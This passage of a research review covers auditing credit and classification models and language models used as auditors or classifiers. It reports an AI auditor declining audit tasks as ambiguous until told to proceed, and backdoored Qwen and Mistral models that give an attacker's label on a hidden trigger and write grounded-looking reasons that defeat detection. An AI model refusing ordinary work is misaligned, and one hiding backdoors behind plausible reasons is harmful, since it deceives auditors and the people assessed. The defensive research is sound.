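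GPT-6 Astra made more reports about the clean models than about the flawed ones, averaging 17.3 per run against 10.0. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 clean runs. If 10 of 100 banks had a seriously faulty model and a regulator acted on any listed problem, then at that rate it would act against about 79 of the 90 other banks. The order of the list helps only partly. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but lists for clean models also have a first item, and in 11 runs that item described a problem the model did not have.

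A pattern that a model has really learned may also not hold for the people it describes. Liu and Yang took 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had found in the clean models and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11 per cent held, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. When they kept only relationships that also held in the training data, the figure rose to 33 per cent, about the same as the 30 per cent for a simple statistical scan.

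#### The script's perfect score

Liu and Yang also wrote an audit script that used only queries. It found all 24 planted flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. This looks like a clear win over the language model, but the comparison favours the script in three ways:

- Its programmers knew the three kinds of flaw and wrote a search for each.
- They gave it a list of established risk factors with their correct directions, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge.
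- It measured problems in the same way as the check, with thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were almost bound to pass.

An earlier version of the script found none of the planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and Liu and Yang changed its search before the main test. Still, the result shows that a short program can be enough to find a fault once people know what kind to look for.

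GPT-6 Astra also had help from its instructions, which didn't mention planted flaws but asked for exactly three kinds of problem: subgroups, wrong directions and steps. The test therefore doesn't show whether it would find a kind of fault that the instructions didn't name.

An auditor looking for discrimination by proxy cannot assume that the 96 per cent rate applies. The bank's postcode penalty, for example, is neither a step nor an under-predicted or over-predicted subgroup. The subgroup check measures how far a group departs from a sum of separate effects, and the postcode's effect is one of those. The penalty would count as a wrong direction only if the auditor had already decided that living in a P = 1 postcode should not raise the risk. The auditor should therefore plant proxy penalties and measure the rate again.

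### Other tests of language models as auditors

When a flaw is added directly to a model's output, its size is known exactly, but real faults usually come from the training data. An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), trained a network on simulated patients whose records understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds for this group were 1.60 too low. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs where it could do calculations, three with access to the network's weights and three with only its predictions. On an unbiased version of the network, it raised one false alarm in six runs.

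When the language model had the weights but could not run code, it declined most of the audit and repair tasks under the standard one-sentence instruction, often arguing that they had no unique answer. Telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and proceed ended the refusals, but it still found the biased group in only two of three runs. An auditor should therefore test the whole set-up, including the instructions and tools, because the result may not hold when the same model is used differently.

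Scripts did less well in this study. One missed the biased group completely. Another found it in under a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65, although its programmers knew the form of the fault.

Flaws planted through training data can also turn out differently from what the researcher intended. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. In four pilot networks, they had hidden one of the protocol's four rules. All four also had a fault that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing anatomical structure, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, found the planted flaw each time but never reported the other one, so a score based only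 on planted flaws would have recorded four complete successes.

In the main test, Claude Opus 5.5 read the networks' weights without running any code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but did worse on the five healthy ones. It cleared two without being pressed for a final answer, cleared a third tentatively, raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. For a regulator who has to approve models, the results on the healthy networks are more worrying than those on the flawed ones.

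Nusrat and Nusrat also tested Claude Opus 5.5 without the weights, allowing it up to 150 queries instead. It found all five hidden rules and shifted thresholds, and correctly reported no fault in the one healthy network. The hardest flaw was a trigger that affected only requests with a missing structure and a tumour target volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, in a permitted range of 80 to 400. If a fifth of random requests have a missing structure, one in 400 would activate the trigger, and 150 random queries would have about a 31 per cent chance of including one. Claude Opus 5.5 chose its own queries and found the trigger in one of three networks.

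Language models can also stop too early. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built 130 image-recognition models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach (*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, 2025). Their agent proposes a dependency, generates images that should score high or low if it is right, and revises the proposal if the scores don't match. They also planted two dependencies in each of ten further models. The agent identified both in four of the five models that required both attributes, but in only one of the five where either attribute was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A bank's auditor who has confirmed a postcode penalty should therefore keep looking for other dependencies.

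### Explanations and people who do not know the fault

Researchers tested explanation methods with planted flaws before they tested language models that way. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on pictures of birds, always against the sky, and dogs, always in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to recognise the backgrounds, and feature attributions correctly highlighted them. The methods did worse when the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the training images, because the attributions for those images looked much the same as they did with correct labels.

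The researchers then showed attributions to 54 people and asked them to rate whether a company should sell each model. The model that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the attribution method, so participants had doubts but did not firmly reject it. They rejected models with other faults more decisively, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A model with a hidden bias may make few obvious mistakes, so people cannot rely on wrong predictions to detect it.

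One weakness of the 2020 test was that the researchers knew which background to look for when they scored the attributions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested known and unknown faults separately. They trained models to rely on an irrelevant mark, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Attributions usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it, but gave little sign of a fault on images without it. The attributions also tended to give false alarms, highlighting the tag in models that ignored it.

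Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not use) to 5 (definitely use), and warned only some of them about possible irrelevant signals. These are the median ratings for the faulty models:

| What people saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attributions | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
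| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had been warned and were shown the importance of named concepts leaned towards rejection. Someone has to name the suspect concept before that method can be used.

The researchers had a simpler way to confirm that a model relied on the tag. They added the tag to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction changed to the class associated with the tag. They counted a model as faulty only if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time. This matched-pair test gives a clear result once someone thinks to check for the tag.

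Two studies from 2026 suggest that people still overlook faults they are not expecting. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Of the 28 people who saw only the candidates' profiles, the predictions and a note on who had built the model, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer noticed when the researchers added accuracy figures, charts and similar candidates, and nobody in any group described the rule fully. People who saw all the material agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others.

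All the added material was accurate, but Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out feature importance, which would have exposed the rule. Their result shows that true but irrelevant information can make a discriminatory model more convincing, and a bank also chooses what its explanations include. Because of the omission, the result does not show that a complete explanation would have failed.

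*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people would give a lower rating to a simulated system that relied on something irrelevant. The system judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained each decision with five images it treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the system was using the background. An instruction video had warned the 59 participants that too much similarity could mean the system would fail elsewhere. Even so, 40 rated it about the same whether the backgrounds matched or varied, 14 preferred matching backgrounds, and only 5 preferred varied ones.

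People do better when someone tells them to look for bias and a tool points to it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with fairness scores for different groups. When asked, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute they chose. Accuracy rose with time spent on the task, but not with understanding of the scores. A person can apparently find the worst score without knowing what it measures, so the answer still needs checking.

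None of these participants could send their own queries, and few were professional auditors. The studies test what people notice in material someone else has prepared, which is also what most applicants and many officials have to work with.

### Letting a program check each proposal

Language models and people can think of faults that nobody has programmed a search for, but their reports are unreliable. A program can check a specific claim with little effort, but someone has to make the claim first. An auditor should therefore have a language model or a person propose faults, and have a program test each one on the audited model before anyone acts on it.

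Suppose a language model reports that the bank adds 0.7 to the score for a P = 1 postcode and subtracts 0.2 for incomes above €3,000. The program submits the refused applicant's details with both postcodes, and the scores differ by 0.7, which confirms the first claim. It then submits two applications that differ only in income, at €2,990 and €3,010. The scores differ by 0.012, as expected from the ordinary weight on income, so the program rejects the second claim.

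The check has to test the specific claim that the report makes. If the report says that the model treats a certain kind of applicant badly, the program should query the model on applicants of that kind rather than average over all applicants. It should then measure how large the effect is and how many real applicants it affects, and compare both with limits set beforehand. Liu and Yang's rule combined these questions, which is why it rejected many reports that were true but minor.

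Checking a method's reports can remove false ones, but it cannot recover the faults the method missed. If the bank returns scores, the auditor can estimate how many faults a method misses by testing it on planted ones, without access to the model's internals. A colleague secretly alters the scores before passing them on, for example by adding 0.7 for applicants in one income band, and the auditor then runs the method as usual. If the method misses a planted penalty of that size, its failure to report one in the bank's original model is weak evidence that none exists.

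## Checking whether the company's reasons and answers are honest

The methods described so far work only if the bank's explanations and answers come from the model that decides real loans. A bank that wants to pass the audit can choose explanations that make its model look better than it is, give the auditor more favourable answers than its customers get, or hand over a data sample that hides the people it treats worst. Auditors can catch some of this, but every check requires something the bank does not control, such as the decisions other customers received or private records.

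### A supported reason for almost any decision

A reason can be true of the applicant and supported by statistics, yet have had no effect on the decision. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how often a decision-maker could find such a reason. They used ProPublica's records of people scored by COMPAS, with 4,937 people as the public data for checking reasons and another 1,235 as test cases. A reason could mention up to two facts about a person's criminal record or current charge, but not race, sex or age. It counted as supported if people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than the whole group.

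COMPAS had labelled each person low-risk or high-risk, and there was a supported reason for that label in 91.5 per cent of the test cases. For 846 of the 1,235 people, or 68.5 per cent, a decision-maker could have given a supported reason for either label. A system that sorted people purely by race could have given a supported reason in 88 per cent of cases, and one that assigned labels at random could have done so in 83 per cent.

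These figures are high because the decision-maker has many reasons to choose from. Six fields were available, which gives six single facts and 15 pairs, or 21 possible reasons per person. If none of them were really connected with reoffending, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one would look significant would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the real comparisons overlap. Zhou and Joachims deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons, because someone who receives one reason cannot know how many others the decision-maker tried.

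Real facts about a person can also support opposite decisions. The refused loan applicant has a recent default, which is more common among people who fail to repay, but she also earns more than the average applicant, which is more common among people who repay. The bank could cite the default to justify refusing her or the income to justify lending to her.

Zhou and Joachims then tested whether people could expose bad faith by pooling the reasons they were given. A program chose one supporting reason for each decision where it could, this time using up to three facts. The researchers found everyone the reason described and calculated the share who received the same decision. The table lists the average share as "agreement".

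| Decision system | Decisions with a supporting reason | Agreement | Agreement if reasons may mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Sorts people by race | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Always correct | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For COMPAS, about a third of the people a typical reason described had received the opposite label. Agreement was no higher for the system that was always correct, so this mismatch is not in itself evidence of bad faith. A reason with only two or three facts covers many people who differ in other ways, and some of them should get a different decision. The race-based system scored only 0.05 lower. An auditor who saw a figure of 0.62 could not tell whether the company was hiding something or its reasons were merely simple, and Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold separating the two.

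Allowing reasons to mention race raised agreement sharply for the race-based system and by no more than 0.02 for the others. An auditor can make this comparison using recorded decisions and reasons the auditor writes, without the company's explanations. But the race-based system used only race. If a company gave race a small weight, the rise would be smaller and hard to interpret, because agreement rose slightly for the other systems too.

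### Leaving the postcode out of the letter

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that she would have got the loan without her recent default. This is true, but the letter omits that a different postcode would also have been enough. Because one decision can have several correct explanations, an auditor needs a rule for choosing among them before calling the letter selective. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual as cherry-picked if the company's procedure could have produced another one that ranks higher under the rule the company is supposed to follow.

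In the applicant's case, the usual rules do not require the bank to mention the postcode. If the rule is to change as few features as possible, then removing the default, changing the postcode and raising her income all tie. If the rule is to make the smallest change, the postcode either ties with the default or comes last, depending on the scaling, as calculated earlier.

If income is measured in thousands of euros with no further scaling, the bank would also have to mention the postcode to some other people under the smallest-change rule. An applicant with no defaults, P = 1 and an income of €1,250 needs about €1,083 more a month, so changing the postcode is the smaller change. If the bank tells this person to earn more, it has broken its own rule. This applies only to people with no defaults and P = 1 who earn between about €1,167 and €1,333, or about one applicant in 300 with the mix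 assumed earlier. An auditor would need to read about 900 files at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. An auditor who can submit invented applications and request explanations can test such a case directly.

Using census data, Hinns and colleagues also found that detecting a mismatch depends on the rule the company claims to follow and the number of cases checked. In their example, the company avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status, and the auditor has its model, code and random seeds. When the company claimed to give the smallest overall change, the auditor could see the mismatch in the first ten cases. When it claimed to change as few features as possible, the auditor could see no mismatch in the first ten cases, but could see one in 8 of the first 100.

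Even if every case matches, the auditor has shown only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations. The company may have chosen its ranking rule after looking at the results, or tried other settings without disclosing them.

An auditor with less access has to judge whether the explanations look worse than they should, but random variation makes this unreliable. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that avoided the sensitive features with runs that could use any feature. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted run looked better because its explanations had fewer changes on average.

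An auditor who has only the explanations is in the weakest position. Hinns and colleagues prove that such an auditor cannot detect cherry-picking if the company could be using any model, any explanation method and any ranking rule. Any explanation is then possible for a given person, so the auditor can never rule out that a higher-ranked one exists.

A limit on the type of model can expose some dishonesty. Suppose a bank says its model is linear but tells some rejected applicants that they should have earned more and others that they should have earned less. A linear model gives income a single weight, so earning more can't help some applicants and hurt others. At least one of the bank's claims is therefore false.

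Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend setting the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect selection afterwards. Regulators or an industry could prescribe the explanation method, the ranking rule and the random seeds. In the running example, they could simply require a bank to disclose any single change to a suspect feature that would reverse a refusal.

### Comparing the reasons given to different people

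In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a dishonest company to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them some other reason. They prove that nobody can expose the bouncer from a single refusal. For any refused person, half of all rules that use only permitted features would also have refused her, because each rule that refuses her has an opposite that admits her. The bouncer can base his stated reason on one of the rules that refuse her.

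A second person can provide the missing evidence if they have the same permitted features as the first but get a different decision. The permitted features alone cannot have determined both decisions in such an "incoherent pair". Le Merrer and Trédan also prove the converse, that a model that uses a forbidden feature must produce at least one incoherent pair among its possible inputs.

The refused applicant and her colleague across the postcode line are an incoherent pair if the bank claims to use only defaults and income. They do not contradict a letter that merely mentions her default, because the bank could reply that it considered the default together with something else. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of the features the bank says it uses. Customers who compare letters will rarely find someone with exactly the same pay and record. If the bank accepts that higher pay can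 only help, a refused customer can also show the inconsistency by finding someone with the same record and lower pay who got the loan.

To see how long the search might take, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit records. They took four features that a lender might want to hide (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) and replaced each test applicant's values with another person's. Swapping all four reversed 4.25 per cent of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status reversed 0.27 per cent. They report that an auditor would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident of finding a reversal. Those numbers correspond to 99.9 per cent confidence. The earlier formula for matched pairs gives 107 and about 1,700 for 99 per cent. The bank in the running example would be easier to catch, because changing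 the postcode reverses about 30 per cent of decisions, so 13 pairs would be enough.

If the auditor finds no incoherent pair, the model may still use a forbidden feature in cases the auditor did not try. The check also fails if the bank answers the auditor with a different model that ignores the postcode, since that model has no incoherent pairs.

### Unusual answers to test inputs

LIME and SHAP send a model many altered copies of an application, and these copies often look unlike anything a real person would submit. An auditor who relies on such explanations should check that the model treats the copies as it treats real applications. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, do this with a reference set of real cases that the auditor has collected. For each input, the auditor finds the most similar reference cases and calculates

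score = d(other) / [d(other) + d(same)]

Here d(same) is the typical distance from the input to similar cases that got the same answer, and d(other) is the typical distance to those that got the other answer. Suppose the model refuses an altered application, and the typical distance is 3 to similar applicants it refused and 1 to those it accepted. The score is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, which is low because the closest applicants got the opposite answer. The auditor scores real cases and altered copies, and becomes suspicious if the copies score much lower overall.

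Carmichael and Scheirer tested the method on COMPAS, German credit and US crime data. It caught every dishonest model without flagging an honest one, but only if the auditor chose the right threshold for the difference between the two sets of scores. Any threshold between 0 and 0.12 worked with SHAP, but only one between 0.11 and 0.12 worked with LIME. LIME's copies are less realistic, so even honest models gave odd answers to them. An auditor who does not already know which models are honest could easily miss this narrow range.

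A second program discards the inputs that received unusual answers and rebuilds the explanation from the rest. On the COMPAS data, this revealed that race was an important hidden factor in one model.

The auditor needs real cases, preferably ones the company did not use to train its model, but may not need many. The scores were nearly as reliable with a tenth of the COMPAS data as with all of it. The researchers tested the method against only one known kind of manipulation. Because the auditor submits both the real cases and the altered copies, the method cannot show whether customers get the same answers as the auditor.

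### Private records and second sources

Outside researchers have already found discrepancies of this kind. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, cite two cases involving Meta. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, critics pointed to differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study. Either discrepancy may have been unintentional.

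Garcia Bourrée and colleagues have the auditor check whether the answers are fair and whether an honest company could plausibly have given them. To judge plausibility, the auditor needs prior knowledge of what a competent model would answer. The researchers prove that this knowledge gives no protection if the company has it too, because the company can then give answers that are both fair and plausible, as long as such answers exist. An auditor should therefore not rely on a public dataset, which the company can also use, to detect dishonesty.

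An auditor can sometimes catch dishonest answers by using a private set of cases with known outcomes. Suppose the auditor has another lender's records of 400 borrowers, 200 from each group, and knows who repaid. The bank's real model is wrong about 60 of them, and the auditor will accuse the bank of dishonesty if its answers are wrong about 100 or more. To hide a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups by changing decisions in one group, the bank has to change 20 answers. Even if all 20 become wrong, the total is only 80, so the auditor doesn't catch the bank. To hide a gap of 30 points, the bank has to change 60 answers, and the auditor catches it if at least 50 of those changes turn right answers into wrong ones.

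A dishonest change can also correct a mistake, so the chance of detection depends on the correct answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate this chance for a company that changes as few answers as possible, assuming all plausible models are equally likely. If the correct answers would give the groups equal approval rates, the chance is zero, because moving towards equal rates does not make the company's answers implausible. The chance rises as the gap in the correct answers grows relative to the error the auditor tolerates. A stricter limit on errors would catch more dishonest companies, but it could also lead the auditor to accuse an honest company whose model is not very accurate.

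The auditor can avoid judging plausibility by getting real decisions from a second source. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention earlier work in which the auditor reached the same system through another channel, such as an additional programming interface. Customers' decision letters also work. Suppose the bank answers the auditor as though its formula had no postcode term. The auditor collects letters from randomly chosen applicants in P = 1 postcodes and submits the same applications as queries. About 30 per cent of the answers will differ from the letters, so with nine letters the auditor has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch.

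A mismatch may have an innocent cause. The bank may have updated its model since it sent the letter, or the customer may have misremembered what she wrote on the form, so the auditor needs the dates and the original applications. The auditor also learns nothing from the comparison if the bank controls both sources, or if the people it treats differently never come forward.

### What the company can change after the audit

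A bank can answer every query truthfully and replace its model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much worse the new model could be. In their setting, the auditor checks the decisions on B people from a known list of applicants, and the company must keep those decisions but can change all the others. N is the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap between groups. It includes everyone whom the company refused in the favoured group and everyone whom it accepted in the other group. Whichever B people the auditor picks, the company can increase the gap by at least

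(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group. If B is greater than N, the bound is zero. When the groups are equal in size, the bound is exact for an auditor who chooses the B people as well as possible.

Suppose the list contains 10,000 applicants, half from each group, and the bank refuses 30 per cent of both. N is then 1,500 + 3,500 = 5,000. As calculated earlier, 1,540 random queries are enough to estimate the current gap to within 5 percentage points. But even if the auditor picked the best possible 1,540 people, the bank could later widen the gap by (5,000 − 1,540)/5,000, or 69 points. To limit the increase to 5 points, the auditor would have to check 4,750 of the 5,000 people whose decisions the bank might want to change.

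An auditor who also wants the sample to reflect the bank's present behaviour leaves the bank more room. If the sample has equal numbers from both groups, and its gap must be within a tolerance α of the true gap, the bound for groups of equal size becomes

[N − (B/2)(1 + t)] / s

where t is the present gap plus α. With no present gap, a tolerance of 5 points and 1,540 queries, the bank could widen the gap by 84 points. A representative sample has to include many people whose decisions the bank has no reason to change, and checking them does nothing to restrain it.

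Both bounds assume that the company can change any person's decision without affecting anyone else's, but real models are less flexible. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the bounds allow. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression could change very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people.

The type of model therefore matters more here than the choice of queries. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies audits in which the company declares its type of model in advance. Verma and colleagues cite its proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no method of choosing queries does better than random choice. If the bank had to keep using a logistic regression on three features, the scores from four queries would determine the whole formula. But the auditor would need some way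 to enforce that requirement after the audit, or would have to test again.

### Several auditors working together

Hospitals, employers or civil society organisations may each have too few cases for a reliable audit, and privacy rules may prevent them from sharing those cases. They can instead share counts of how many people from each group they submitted and how many of them got a favourable answer. Adding up the counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of favourable answers as one large audit. But one of the auditors may be working for the company and report false counts.

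Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose a defence called Auditopus. The auditors send their queries in rounds, and each new report gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the same auditor's earlier reports:

weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

S is the number of standard deviations between an auditor's new counts and those expected from its earlier ones, capped at 8. Suppose an auditor reports that the bank approved 60 of 150 minority applicants in the first round and 120 of 150 in the second. The second figure is 10 standard deviations above the expected 60, so S is 8 and the report gets a weight of 1/81. Chance variation lowers the weight of honest reports too, but the method does not penalise an honest auditor for having unusual applicants, because it compares each auditor only with its own earlier reports.

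Biswas and colleagues tested this on a language model that identified people's occupations from biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The true gaps were about 27, 15 and 6 percentage points, and the standard allowed 5. Without a defence, 97 per cent of the audits wrongly cleared the model. Using the median of the auditors' favourable-answer rates reduced this to 24 per cent, and Auditopus reduced it to 3 per cent. All the errors with Auditopus involved the model with the 6-point gap. That model passed 20 per cent of the audits with 19 dishonest auditors, because a small shift was enough to bring its gap within the limit.

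The method requires most auditors to be honest and the honest ones to know one another's identities. Biswas and colleagues also assumed that the dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the company cannot tell audit queries from ordinary ones. If the company can recognise an audit query, every honest auditor may report the same misleading answers, and comparing their reports will not reveal that the answers are misleading. They mention other work that tries to prevent this by hiding the auditor's queries in a larger set.

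### Proving which model made a decision

Cryptography can show that the bank decides real cases with the same model the auditor certified. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, and the bank cannot later find different weights that match it. The auditor then tests the committed model. For each real decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced this output from this input but reveals nothing else about the model. If the bank switches to another model, it can no longer produce valid proofs.

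The protocol in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (see the section on access) extends this idea from single decisions to the gap between groups over a recorded set of queries.

The auditor needs the bank's cooperation, because only the bank can produce the proofs, and producing them takes much more computing power than making the decisions. Someone also has to check the proofs, because if customers receive decisions without them and nobody objects, the bank can use any model it likes.

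A valid proof confirms only that the bank did the calculation correctly. It would not show whether the bank entered the wrong income for an applicant or whether an employee overruled the model afterwards. Biswas and colleagues similarly object that proofs in joint audits can show that the auditors combined their figures correctly, but not that the figures came from the model's real answers. A proof about the gap between groups also covers only the decisions in the recorded set. Each customer therefore needs a way to check that the bank included her decision, with the same application data and the same result that she received.

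## Auditing language models that explain their own decisions

A language model used as a classifier can return a written reason with each decision. An employer might send it a CV and a job advert and receive "reject", followed by a sentence about the applicant's experience. LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation from a model's answers, but here the audited model writes the explanation itself. Nothing ensures that this explanation describes what produced the decision. BAFA can measure the gap between groups in such a model's decisions, but it does not examine the reasons.

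Asking for a reason may also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that asking language models to explain their predictions affects the predictions' accuracy. An auditor should therefore use the employer's exact instructions, including any request for a reason. The auditor should also send each input several times, because the answers may vary at random.

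### Three tests on one CV

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, distinguish between whether a written reason is grounded in the input, whether it supports the label, and whether it caused the decision. A reason can be grounded in the input and support the label without having caused the decision.

Suppose an employer wants a payroll clerk with at least two years of payroll experience. One applicant's CV lists 14 months as a payroll assistant, five years as a shop manager, and voluntary work as treasurer of a women's football club. The model rejects her, and its stated reason is that she has "only 14 months of payroll experience".

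To test grounding, the auditor looks for the cited fact in the CV and finds it. This check can catch many errors. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave language models quiz questions with a short profile of each possible answer, and asked them what was missing from the profile of an answer they had ruled out. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

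To test whether the reason supports the label, the auditor shows the reason and the job advert to a reader who has not seen the label, and asks which decision the reason favours. Fourteen months is less than the required two years, so the reader should answer "reject". The auditor should also include reasons given for accepting applicants, or readers may learn to answer "reject" every time.

To test whether the stated reason caused the rejection, the auditor changes 14 months to 30 months, leaves the rest of the CV alone, and queries the model again. If the model still rejects her, the auditor restores the 14 months and deletes the word "women's". If the model now recommends an interview, and repeated queries give the same results, the word caused the rejection, even though the stated reason was true and relevant.

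The stated reason may be true even if the decision does not change. If the advert also required a certificate that the applicant lacked, correcting her experience alone would not get her an interview. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines refusals like this, in which each of several reasons is enough on its own, so correcting only one changes nothing. The auditor should correct both shortcomings together, check that the decision changes, and then restore them one at a time.

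A changed decision can also mislead, because even an irrelevant edit may change the model's answer. Rastogi compared two additions to the ruled-out answer's profile: a sentence supplying the missing fact and an irrelevant sentence of similar length. With four possible answers, the relevant sentence made three models switch to that answer significantly more often than the irrelevant one did. The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the first three when there were six possible answers. An auditor should also make an irrelevant edit to the same part of the CV for comparison.

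Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turn the cause test into two scores for each fact f:

necessity(f) = share of repeated queries in which changing only f changes the decision

sufficiency(f) = share of repeated queries in which keeping f and removing the other changeable facts preserves the decision

For the payroll applicant, the sufficiency test keeps the 14 months and blanks out the shop and the football club. A model might reject any nearly empty CV, so the auditor should also test a version with all three blanked out.

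*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence. An auditor can detect this by testing only the cited fact. An explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that did have influence, so the auditor also has to test facts the model did not mention. Both failures matter under US credit law, which requires a lender to give accurate reasons and, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, to include every principal reason.

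### Groundedness Drift

Liu and Zou used grounding to detect hidden tampering, in which someone trains a model to give a chosen label whenever an input contains a secret signal. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose it. Their method, Groundedness Drift, asks for a label and a short reason, then calculates

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the reason's content words that also appear in the input. Similarity compares the reason with the closest clause in the input and gives distinctive words more weight. The auditor calculates the drift for 256 clean inputs and, for each label, sets a cut-off that about 5 per cent of them exceed. A person reviews any later input whose drift is above the cut-off. This method needs one query per input and no knowledge of the signal.

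The researchers tampered with two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, in four ways. The five tasks covered two sets of film reviews, question types, toxic comments and news topics. Before screening, at least 98.7 per cent of inputs with the signal received the attacker's label. The table shows how well drift separated these inputs from clean ones, and how many still received the attacker's label without being sent for review. The last two rows come from a separate test in which the attacker had also trained the model to write convincing reasons.

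| Model and task | AUC | Attacks that got through | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, all five tasks | 0.993 to 1.000 | 0 to 1.4% | Up to 3.7% |
| Qwen, all tasks except news | 0.983 to 1.000 | 0 to 1.9% | Up to 3.7% |
| Qwen, news | 0.749 to 0.994 | 1.2 to 50.3% | Up to 3.3% |
| Qwen, news, reasons also tampered with | 0.365 to 0.565 | 69 to 92% | 10% |
| The same, with follow-up questions | 0.630 to 0.670 | 46 to 63% | 10% |

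When the attacker tampered only with the labels, Groundedness Drift beat every other detector in the comparison. It works because the tampering changes the label without teaching the model to write a reason that fits the text. If the attacker also trains the model to base its reasons on the input, the method does little better than chance, and sometimes worse.

In the follow-up questions, the auditor asks the model for exact quotations that support its label. The auditor then asks it to classify the quotations alone, the text without them, and separate parts such as the headline. These checks helped, but about half of the attacks still got through, partly because the tampered model also answers the follow-up questions.

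Low drift is weak evidence that a model does not discriminate. The reason "only 14 months of payroll experience" overlaps with the CV whether or not the decision was based on the football club. Even the false statement "no payroll experience" would have low drift if the CV contained those words.

### How often the stated reason matters

#### Medicine

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked it again. The answer changed for only 23.3 per cent of the concepts, with a rate of 21 per cent when the original answer was correct and 40 per cent when it was wrong.

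This does not show that three-quarters of the reasons were false, because a clear case often contains several signs of the same illness, and a model can still reach the diagnosis when one is removed. That may be why correct answers had the lower figure. Some changes in the answers may also be unrelated to the edits. In the paper's worked example, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as changing the answer, although the case as printed never mentions the syndrome.

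*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a test that removes all the stated reasons for a rejection at once. Language models judged whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers rewrote the record to remove every obstacle the model had listed, then asked it again. Depending on the system, the decision changed in only 26.6 to 65.0 per cent of cases. Even if a patient was rejected for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, the decision should have changed unless the model had left some of them out, which would make its explanation incomplete. But a clinician who reviewed a sample of the edits judged only about 80 per cent of them valid, so faulty edits may explain some of the unchanged decisions.

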